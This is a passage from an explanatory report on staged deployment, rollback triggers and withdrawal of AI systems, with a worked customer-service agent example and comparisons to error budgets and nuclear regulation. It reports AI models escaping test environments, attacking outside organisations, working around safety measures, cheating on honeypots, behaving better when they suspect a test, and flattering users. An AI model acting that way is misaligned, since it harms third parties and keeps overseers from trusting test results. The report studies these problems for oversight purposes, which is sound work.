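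The department acted 22 days after the crash. It may have needed that time to investigate, or it may have acted only when it understood what Cruise had left out. Either way, Cruise's poor disclosure probably exposed other pedestrians to the same fault for longer.

The suspension returned Cruise to an earlier stage of release but let it keep its permit to test cars with a human safety driver. The department set no end date and gave Cruise a list of steps to complete before it could apply to have the suspended permits back.

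OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city, not just in California, and that its chief executive and other senior managers left. Fortune (2024) adds that the company faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and offered to pay $75,000, while the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise far more than the state's fine.

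### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's models were in a test environment when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the company could not simply recall a product. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes how it tightened its controls over the following months. The pause for which OpenAI has given dates followed a separate, smaller breach, in which monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap.

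An 11-day pause before release delays the developer but takes no service away from customers. The pause also followed an early warning, since OpenAI reported only limited internet access. But in July the company learned of the attack from the victim, days after it happened.

OpenAI has since turned this response into a rollback trigger. If a research model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. The company says it can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If the system that does this becomes unavailable, the output also stops, so the model does not keep running without controls. The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to notice the problem. California alleges at least 80 escapes from OpenAI's test environments, so one pause with a known date is weak evidence of how the company usually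 responds.

| Case | Trigger | Speed | Main cost | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | Reported jailbreak | One day after the government heard of it | All users lost the model for about 18 days | New classifier and reporting duties, with the government deciding |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | User feedback and internal monitoring | First fix after about two days, full reversal within about two more | Very little, as the old version returned | New launch checks, with OpenAI deciding |
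| Cruise, 2023 | Crash, then incomplete disclosure | 22 days after the crash | Service stopped in all cities and executives left | Steps set by the state, with no time limit |
| OpenAI research models, 2026 | Monitors caught unauthorised internet access | Not public | 11 days of training and testing | Gap closed, with OpenAI deciding |

### What can block a withdrawal

In each of these cases one company ran the system and could stop it. Nobody has that control over a model whose weights are public. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back GPT-4o if it had been an open model. The company could have published a corrected version, but each person with the old one would have had to choose to replace it.

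Even excellent compliance would not help much. If 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model and 9,900 delete it, the remaining 100 can make as many new copies as they like, whereas a carmaker that repairs 9,900 of 10,000 cars with bad brakes has removed 99 percent of the danger. This problem also affected the Fable 5 dispute. One of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company that has published the weights of several Kimi models. An order from Washington can affect models on Anthropic's servers, but not copies on other people's computers.

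Customers quickly come to depend on a system. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days, yet the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country were already using it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. After a few years of use, the pressure against a withdrawal would be much greater. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 to make way for GPT-5, users protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI was not acting on a safety order, but a regulator who tried to withdraw a popular model could expect similar protests.

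Withdrawing a system can also remove protection. Glasswing's members were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did, and the shutdown stopped that work for two weeks or more. Lutnick's order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the engineers who could have helped with the repair. He exempted the foreign employees two weeks later, in the letter that restored Mythos 5.

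Much of the disruption from withdrawing a system depends on whether there is a fallback. GPT-4o's users got the previous version, Cruise could put safety drivers back in its cars, and people who tried to reach Fable 5 got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8. But a company has to keep the old version running or keep enough trained staff to do the work by hand, and it will be tempted to cut them if it has not needed either for a year. The retailer with the customer-service agent could restore human replies in an hour if it still employed the people who used to write them.

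The fallback model can also have the same fault as the model it replaces. If a jailbreak works on both, a rollback only gives the attacker a slightly weaker tool. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found in its tests that the fallback was no weaker for the flaws in question.

Rival models still on sale cause a similar problem. Withdrawing one model reduces danger only by the difference between that model and the next best one an attacker can get. In June officials thought the difference was large, because they believed that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic thought there was no difference in what the jailbreak revealed. Both could be right, because the officials were judging the whole model and Anthropic was judging only what the jailbreak revealed. The difference shrinks as competitors catch up, so a government that wanted withdrawal to work would eventually need rules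 for every model above a given level. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies.

Sudden withdrawals might also make companies less willing to report problems, such as a jailbreak they find in a partner's model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI labs from being open with the government. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their company had "snitched".

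So far the government has received more information. Anthropic promised to report significant jailbreaks, and two weeks after the shutdown OpenAI limited its next model to approved customers at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit their models if they don't cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted regulators to hold such a power in reserve, but in their scheme companies can see which step comes next. Lutnick only reserved the right to adjust the controls "should circumstances change", which gives Anthropic very little indication of which jailbreak would bring the controls back.

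## Does good conduct at an early stage predict conduct later?

People deciding whether to move a system up a stage, or to bring it back after a withdrawal, usually rely on its record so far. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) write in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* that a medical AI system's autonomy should be "earned through accumulated evidence". Their proposed system starts by flagging problems for clinicians, later recommends solutions, and finally acts by itself on a few well-defined tasks. But a clean record may be too short to reveal a rare harm. It may also come from easier conditions, an older version of the system, or a model that behaved well because it recognised a test.

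### How much a clean record can rule out

Suppose a system has handled *n* cases without harming anybody, and each case carried the same chance of harm, *p*, independently of the others. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set an upper limit on *p* by finding the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". For 100 clean cases, the exact answer is 2.95 percent and the rule gives 3 percent.

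| Clean cases | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Harms in the next 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

If Utah's acne pilot found no harm by its 100-patient threshold, the true rate of harm could therefore still be as high as 3 percent. If it found none by its 500-patient threshold, the rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. Those rates might be acceptable when the harm is irritated skin, but not when a drug could kill.

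Showing that the rate of harm is below one in a million takes about three million cases without harm. If the rate is one in a million, a pilot with 500 cases has a one in 2,000 chance of producing any harm, and a later stage with ten million cases would produce about ten harms.

These limits are worst cases, and a system with 500 clean cases may well be safe. Reviewers also have evidence beyond the count, such as the decades in which doctors have prescribed a cream. But no early stage could be long enough to give confidence that a system won't cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. That confidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as tests of the model's capabilities or limits on what it is allowed to do.

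A long record still counts after one harmful case. By the same method, a system with one harm in 500 cases has an upper limit of about 0.9 percent on its harm rate, slightly below the 1 percent for a system with 300 clean cases.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every harm. If reviewers notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) shows how hard it is to be sure of noticing every harm. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models wrote and did) from security tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, among transcripts it had overlooked. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others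 as severe.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. The first rate looks much more reassuring mainly because about 98 percent of transcripts in the wider search showed no sign of internet access. A safety record should count only cases in which the harm could have happened.

The cases are not independent, either. If a fault affects only one kind of patient, and one patient in 2,000 is of that kind, a pilot with 500 patients has a 78 percent chance of including none of them.

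### New tools, new users and new versions

Thieves have little reason to attack the retailer's customer-service agent until it reaches stage three and can issue refunds. A year of problem-free conversations before then would show that it answers politely and keeps addresses private, but very little about how it handles a customer with a forged receipt.

A new tool can change the effects of a system's conduct, as a test in July 2026 showed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that ship with Fable 5 were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In a sealed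 environment, the same conduct could not have affected them.

Because of differences like this, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), would base an agent's freedom on the whole setting: the model, the software that lets it act, and the organisation around it. A coding agent can have a lot of freedom if its changes are easy to undo, but the same agent should have much less if it sends commands to a chemical plant. Their scheme also lets a company reduce an agent's freedom without deciding that the agent has become less capable.

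Updating a model makes its record out of date, even if the setting stays the same. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task. But it was somewhat more willing than Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, to cooperate with misuse and to believe people who said they had authorisation.

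METR (2026), an outside evaluator, assessed each update separately. It had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1, along with scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied. It then tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, which it considered a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR wrote up these observations about seven weeks before the release, so even a fresh test may not cover the exact version customers get. Both evaluations measured how well the models do AI research, not how well they behave.

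If every update reset the count, a frequently updated product would never build up much of a record. At 1,000 conversations a day, the retailer's agent would have 30,000 clean ones by the time a monthly update replaced it. Developers therefore rely partly on the records of earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with its previous models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones, but it also warns that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Some credit for an older model's record seems reasonable, since a new version usually shares much of its predecessor's training, but nobody knows how much.

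The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal process for AI medical devices. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, a manufacturer can agree on updates with the agency in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will test them and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes generally still need a new application.

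Plans agreed in advance suit a narrow device, such as a program that reads chest X-rays and needs retraining for a new scanner. An update to a general-purpose model may change its conduct in ways nobody could list beforehand, but a regulator could still decide beforehand which tests every update must pass.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested staged updates on a simulated robot. Each new version of a skill had to pass compatibility checks and a test in isolation, then go through shadow deployment, in which it ran alongside the old version without controlling the robot. When every new version was installed directly instead, 60 percent of activations were unsafe by the last of six rounds. The staged process had no unsafe activations and completed 67.4 percent of tasks, compared with 72.9 percent for direct installation.

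Shadow deployment revealed 40 percent of the faults that the isolated tests could not detect. When a new version failed after activation, rollback worked about 80 percent of the time, so developers cannot count on it to undo every bad update. The perfect safety score comes from a small experiment. If each round tested one upgrade, six rounds repeated 15 times make 90 upgrades, and the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about 3 percent on the failure rate.

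### When the system can tell that it is in a test

A parolee's early compliance reflects both character and supervision. The better attendance of probationers in the HOPE program, for example, may mostly reflect the supervision. But parolees know when supervision ends, whereas an AI model can't be sure whether anyone is testing it.

Recent models often suspect that they are being watched. In 96 percent of runs in a UK AISI test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic had also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and that the company said this makes the model's behaviour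 in real use harder to predict.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic tried to identify the transcripts in which awareness of a test did shape a concrete choice, using tools that read a model's internal activity. It found them in 43 percent of its audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

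Models do not always say when they suspect a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, suspected a test without saying so in about 29 percent of transcripts. The newsletter article *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* gives figures for the generation before Mythos Preview, including one for normal use.

| Model | What researchers counted | Share |
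|---|---|---|
| Generation before Mythos Preview | Normal use with signs of unspoken suspicion | Under 1% |
| Generation before Mythos Preview | Safety tests with signs of unspoken suspicion | 16% |
| Mythos Preview | Test transcripts with unspoken suspicion | 29% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2, before release | Test runs in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% |

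The figures measure different things, so the rise from 16 to 96 percent is not a trend.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives a rough idea of how much awareness of being tested can matter. The experiment put two Anthropic models in a honeypot, a test that offers an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs, and in 53 percent after peralice added a line saying that the test measured agent behaviour. The same line cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34 percent to 7. Fable 5.2 had hardly cheated in most of peralice's other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

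If those rates held generally, a model that cheated 34 percent of the time would have about a one in 4,000 chance of getting through 20 tests without cheating. For a model that cheated 7 percent of the time, the chance would be 23 percent. Running more tests of the same kind does not correct the error. After 30,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves in settings it recognises as tests, but not on how often it misbehaves elsewhere.

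Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which thinking about being evaluated reduced a model's covert actions. Google DeepMind researchers later found that the effect depended on what Gemini thought the test was for, and that it acted less ethically when it took a scenario for a puzzle. Test results could therefore overstate or understate how safe a model is in use.

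The UK institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared after the July incident, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Only better training would justify giving the newer models more freedom in a staged release.

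### What real use and unannounced checks can add

Bad conduct in a test is still informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July incident in simulation for the UK institute. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of a fault even if the model suspected a simulation. A clean result from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, since the suspicion may be why it behaved well.

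Records from real use avoid part of this problem, because if a model suspects a test in under 1 percent of normal conversations, as in the older figures, that suspicion probably doesn't affect most of its conduct there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that tests before release remain necessary, but recommends relying mainly on staged deployment, live data and repeated authorisation for control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer should also be able to show that its model never tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use, and that outside evaluators need deep, lasting access to check this. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety measures.

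The value of data from real use depends on whether people can see what the model did. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make this possible in the UK institute's pre-release tests. Many are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A log that shows no problems is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of good conduct when it comes from a newer model than from an older one.

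A developer can also mix checks into ordinary use without announcing them. The retailer could hire people to pose as customers and ask its agent for somebody else's address. If one real conversation in 10,000 includes such a request, 1,000 conversations a day produce about three such requests a month. Ten posed requests a day would add 300 a month, enough to bring the upper limit on the leak rate down to 1 percent if the agent refuses them all. That limit would cover only the kinds of request the testers thought of.

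These checks have to look like real use. UK AISI found that every model it tested could, when asked, reliably tell the institute's test scenarios from records of real use, though models may not do this unprompted. To make its tests more convincing, the institute has built a tool on Petri, an open-source testing program, that simulates realistic deployment settings.

Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, suggest making real use look more like a test. A model that behaves well only when it might be under evaluation would have a reason to behave well all the time. The idea has had little discussion. One risk is that a model that was less sure its customers were real might treat them worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated.

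## Setting conditions and rollback triggers: a worked example

A good early record cannot rule out a serious fault, so whoever oversees an AI system has to decide in advance how to respond to a warning sign. Suppose the retailer's customer-service agent from the earlier examples has reached stage three, where it issues refunds and changes account details for 50,000 customers. The retailer, the agent and all the figures are invented. An operations team runs the agent, and a separate review team, which reports to the board, decides whether the agent has complied with its conditions.

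The retailer first has to decide what the agent may do without asking. It lets the agent issue small refunds alone but requires a person's approval for larger ones and for new bank details. The retailer can usually reclaim a small refund, but it cannot recover money that has reached a thief's bank account or undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as "eyes on", the third of their five levels of permitted autonomy. At that level, a person approves the agent's actions unless the organisation can reverse them or has another way to limit the damage.

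### Ten conditions, cut to six

The retailer's lawyers, managers and engineers have each asked for conditions, ten in all. The table groups them by what a breach would indicate and gives the effect each one has while the agent complies with it.

| | Condition | Kind | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No customer's details go to anyone else | Limit on harm | Limits harm | Keep |
| 2 | A person approves refunds above $200 | Warning signal | Limits harm | Keep |
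| 3 | A person approves new bank details or email addresses | Warning signal | Limits harm | Merge with 2 |
| 4 | A weekly check of 110 refunds finds fewer than three wrong | Warning signal | Predicts harm | Keep |
| 5 | The agent uses only approved tools | Warning signal | Predicts harm | Keep |
| 6 | Customers rate the agent at least 4 out of 5 | Warning signal | None that is reliable | Drop |
| 7 | Monitoring runs whenever the agent runs | Process | Lets reviewers see | Keep |
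| 8 | The weekly log arrives by Monday | Process | Lets reviewers see | Keep |
| 9 | A monthly report summarises the logs | Process | Repeats 8 | Merge with 8 |
| 10 | Replies open with the approved greeting | Process | None | Drop |

Customer ratings are an unreliable warning signal because a fraudster who has just received an undeserved refund will give five stars. Users also liked the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI had to reverse. The marketing department can still ask for its greeting, but a missing greeting should not affect whether the agent stays in use.

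Conditions 2 and 3 merge because one piece of software can enforce both by holding the action until a person approves it. If a large refund goes out without approval, that software has failed or the agent has found a way around it. Either is more worrying than an ordinary mistake.

Late logs stay on the list even though they harm nobody and may predict very little, because reviewers learn about most other problems from the logs. If each condition has a 1 percent chance of a breach each month, shortening the list cuts the yearly chance of at least one breach from 70 percent to about 52 percent.

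### From a warning to a response

Condition 4 shows how to work out a trigger. Suppose 1 percent of releases like this one are seriously unsafe because fraudsters can exploit a fault in them, which raises the share of wrong refunds from 1 percent to 4 percent. If reviewers check 110 refunds at random and flag the agent when three or more are wrong, they will flag about 82 percent of unsafe releases and 10 percent of safe ones. The calculations below round these to 80 and 10 percent.

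Because unsafe releases are rare, most flags are false alarms. The chance that a flagged release is unsafe is:

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.008 / 0.107 = 7.5 percent

Let *W* be the cost of withdrawing the agent until engineers have repaired it, and *H* the harm from leaving an unsafe release running. Suppose that returning to stage two, where people handle refunds and account changes, costs a tenth as much as withdrawal and averts 80 percent of the harm. The expected cost of each response to a flag is:

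- **Keep running:** 0.075*H*
- **Return to stage two:** 0.1*W* + 0.2 × 0.075*H* = 0.1*W* + 0.015*H*
- **Withdraw:** *W*

Withdrawal beats doing nothing when *W* < 0.075*H*, so *H* must exceed about 13*W*. Returning to stage two beats doing nothing when 0.1*W* < 0.06*H*, so *H* must exceed about 1.7*W*. Withdrawal beats returning to stage two when 0.9*W* < 0.015*H*, so *H* must exceed about 60*W*.

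An overseer who considered only withdrawing the agent or doing nothing would withdraw it whenever *H* passed 13*W*. Between 13*W* and 60*W* that would be a mistake, because the milder response leads to a smaller total loss.

Suppose withdrawal costs the retailer $200,000, and that it has an equally accurate warning signal for each of three faults.

| Fault | Harm if unsafe | Keep running | Return to stage two | Withdraw |
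|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | $300,000 | **$22,000** | $24,000 | $200,000 |
| Thieves take over accounts | $4 million | $299,000 | **$80,000** | $200,000 |
| Leak of customers' addresses | $20 million | $1.5 million | $319,000 | **$200,000** |

The evidence is equally strong for each fault, but the cheapest response, in bold, differs. The case for withdrawal over a suspected leak is stronger than the table shows, because at stage two the agent would still be talking to customers.

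These thresholds depend heavily on guesses. If 10 percent of releases were unsafe, a flagged release would have a 47 percent chance of being unsafe, and the threshold for choosing withdrawal over a return to stage two would be about 10*W*. If instead the return to stage two averted only half the harm, the threshold would be about 24*W*.

Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single flag. Each flag is eight times as likely for an unsafe release as for a safe one, so it multiplies the odds that the release is unsafe by eight. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, two flags in a row raise the probability that the release is unsafe to 39 percent, and three raise it to 84 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they are not if reviewers keep misreading one type of legitimate refund.

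### When the harm cannot be undone

*H* includes only the harm that the company can't repair. If the retailer recovers 60 percent of wrong refunds, only the other 40 percent belongs in *H*. It can't undo the leak of an address, so the whole loss counts, including the part that falls on customers.

Irreversible harm also makes waiting more dangerous. Suppose the retailer can suspend the agent for a one-day inspection, at a cost of 0.05*W*, and restore it the next morning if the inspector finds nothing. If the harm would build up evenly over 20 days, leaving the agent running during the inspection risks only a twentieth of it, so suspension is worthwhile when *H* is above about 13*W*. If thieves could copy the whole customer database on the first day, leaving the agent running risks all of the harm, which the retailer couldn't undo, so suspension is worthwhile when *H* is above about 0.7*W*.

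Comparing average costs makes sense for losses that a company can absorb many times over. It works badly for a loss that would bankrupt the company, and worse for a catastrophe that would affect a whole society. An overseer facing that kind of harm could set a limit on its probability, such as one in 1,000, and use *W* only to choose among options that meet the limit.

Returning to stage two after a flag would leave about a 1.5 percent chance of the harm, so only withdrawal would meet that limit. But even a release that passes the check has about a 0.2 percent chance of being unsafe, which is also over the limit. The agent should not have reached stage three on that evidence, and a better rollback trigger would not solve the problem.

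### A ladder of four steps

The retailer can now match its six remaining conditions to four responses.

| Step | Trigger | Response | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | One late log | Reviewers record it and collect the log that day | The log arrives |
| 2. Fix by a deadline | One flagged refund check, or a second late log in four weeks | Operations has seven days to find and fix the cause, and reviewers check another 110 refunds within two | A clean second check, or logs on time for four weeks |
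| 3. Return to stage two | Two flagged checks in a row, an unapproved tool, or a skipped approval | People take over refunds and account changes | A written cause, a fix and two clean checks |
| 4. Suspend | Evidence of a leak, monitoring switched off, or a refused inspection | People answer all customers | An independent reviewer confirms the repair |

Reviewers run 52 checks a year, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, so they would still flag a sound agent about five times a year. If the retailer withdrew the agent each time, the result would be revocation churn. On the ladder, a second check would clear most of these flags, and a sound agent would return to stage two about once in two years.

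Three flagged refund checks in a row do not justify suspending the agent for wrong refunds alone. At an 84 percent chance of danger, withdrawal is better than returning the agent to stage two only when *H* is above about 5*W*, and the harm from wrong refunds is 1.5*W*. But a breach can start at any step, so reviewers can suspend the agent before a third leak.

### Who decides, and how the agent comes back

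Companies may plan how to expand a deployment more carefully than how to contract it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, modelled a generic AI developer from public safety frameworks and other documents. They found a named authority that could expand a deployment but none that could contract it. They also found nobody named as responsible for pausing a system or reporting incidents. Companies may have assigned these responsibilities without publishing them, but outsiders can't check.

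The retailer names a duty reviewer who can impose the first three steps at any hour. Any employee can trigger a suspension, an idea that O'Brien and colleagues take from Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. If monitoring fails, software suspends the agent automatically. The head of the review team must confirm a suspension within 48 hours, or it ends. If the duty reviewer wants to impose a lower step than the ladder calls for, they must send the board a written reason.

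Returning to a higher stage should take more agreement than leaving it. O'Brien and colleagues describe how drug companies paused COVID-19 vaccine trials when a participant fell ill. Either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial, but the board then investigated and regulators reviewed its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in several countries to continue one trial. Because approval was slow, the retailer sets a deadline of five working days for each decision on whether to return to the higher stage.

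For any step above the first, reviewers send operations the condition, the evidence and their estimate of the possible harm. Operations has two days to reply, or replies after the suspension if it was urgent. Reviewers can withhold the exact wording of a jailbreak from most staff, but they should show it to the engineers who have to fix the vulnerability.

To return to stage three, the agent needs two clean checks of 110 refunds. An agent with the original fault would pass both about 4 percent of the time, and a sound one about 81 percent. The checks cover only wrong refunds. Under the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 clean cases would be needed to put the rate of any rarer harm below one in 1,000.

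Each condition expires after a year unless reviewers renew it with a reason. This rule is easy to apply to the greeting but hard to apply to a warning signal. If a flag meant a 7.5 percent chance of danger, reviewers would need to see about 39 flags without a real fault before they could reasonably doubt that figure. At five flags a year that would take more than seven years, so companies with similar agents would learn much faster by sharing their results. Reviewers should not drop a limit on harm just because nobody has broken it, since the limit may be the reason nobody has.

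The fallback needs testing too. In the simulated-robot experiment by Qin and colleagues, rollback worked about 80 percent of the time. If the retailer's return to stage two worked that often, it would avert 64 percent of the harm instead of 80, and withdrawal would become the better choice above about 33*W* instead of 60*W*. The retailer therefore tests the return every month by handing refunds back to its staff for an hour without warning them.

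The retailer also buys its agent's underlying model from a developer, which might withdraw the model with little notice. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing fallback plans into contracts, such as switching to an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. Without a fallback plan, the retailer could lose its agent because of a breach by someone else.

### Error budgets in software

Software companies have used a similar trigger for years. An engineering team sets a service-level objective, a target such as 99.9 percent of requests succeeding, and treats the remaining 0.1 percent as an "error budget". Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service that receives a million requests in four weeks and so has a budget of 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds its budget, the team stops all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service meets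 its target again.

The freeze targets a likely source of outages, since Thurgood estimates that changes cause roughly 70 percent of them. He writes that the policy is "not intended to serve as a punishment". The team can keep working on new features if a company-wide network fault caused the errors, or if the errors affected no users. If a single incident uses more than 20 percent of the budget, the team must investigate it even if the service is still within target. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

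An error budget would suit the retailer's refunds, because wrong refunds cost about the same amount each and the retailer can reclaim most of the money. If the agent issues 2,000 refunds in four weeks, a 1 percent budget allows 20 wrong ones. An error budget would not suit address leaks, because the retailer should not plan to allow 20 of them a month.

Critics have found problems with error budgets in practice. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and the first releases afterwards almost inevitably break. The same could happen to an AI agent that misses two months of updates. A freeze might also delay an improvement that would have fixed the fault, which is why Thurgood's exemption for urgent fixes matters.

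Scott (2021), in *Avoiding the 'SLOs as Reliability Theater' trap*, makes the more basic complaint that people start to care about the number instead of what it was supposed to measure. If a team counts every response with a success code as a success, a service can send customers wrong data and still meet its target. The retailer would make the same mistake if it counted every completed refund as a correct one. Scott thinks the danger is greatest when managers impose targets and teams look at them only before a presentation.

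ericmustin's *Notes on Service Level Objectives* reports that practitioners' most common complaint was that companies adopted objectives and then nobody cared about them. Some teams measured errors over a single day, received so many alerts that they got tired of them, and switched them off. The same could happen with the retailer's ladder if step 1 sent a message to every manager.

### How the US nuclear regulator grades violations

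The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades violations by how much they increase the risk of an accident. For many violations, its analysts estimate the rise in the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives the thresholds for the grades.

| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to one in a million |
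| White | One in a million to one in 100,000 |
| Yellow | One in 100,000 to one in 10,000 |
| Red | More than one in 10,000 |

According to NRC's *ROP Framework*, the colours help determine which of five levels of response applies, ranging from routine inspections to extra inspections, formal orders and possible suspension of the licence. For a violation of very low significance, inspectors describe the problem and take no formal action, but the plant must still correct it. The agency can issue a formal notice if the plant doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time or if it broke the rule wilfully.

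The NRC handles some violations outside the colour system, whatever their effect on the reactor. These include false or missing reports, poor records and retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns, and the agency may impose fines for them. Similarly, if the agent switches off monitoring, the retailer suspends it without first calculating the harm.

AI overseers can't copy the colours directly, because they lack the detailed models nuclear engineers have of how a plant can fail. Carlucci and colleagues point out that nobody has an accepted way to break a loss of control over AI into steps with probabilities, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. The retailer can estimate its losses from refund fraud, but a company worried about its model helping to make a weapon would be guessing at the expected harm.

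Risk grades can also be wrong when inspectors misread the evidence. In 2002 workers found a large hole in the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. According to a U.S. House hearing, inspectors had given the plant green findings in every area until then. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that inspectors had known about signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance. A graduated scale would not have helped, because the inspectors did not grade those signs at the right level.

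Regulators have also judged small violations inconsistently. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes a gap between regions in the number of green findings, which peaked in 2013. Serious findings were rare. Over ten years, the procedure that checks whether plants find and fix their own problems produced 972 findings, more than any other procedure, and only 12 were White.

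The agency has since cut back on small findings. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that commissioners voted on 25 March to adopt changes that, together with related ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. Inspectors now record a green finding only if a violation had an actual impact. A flaw that could have made the plant less reliable, but didn't, counts as minor. The staff wanted fewer subjective judgements, but admitted that fewer inspections could delay finding early signs of trouble. The NRC has not published a staff member's formal objection to the new threshold.

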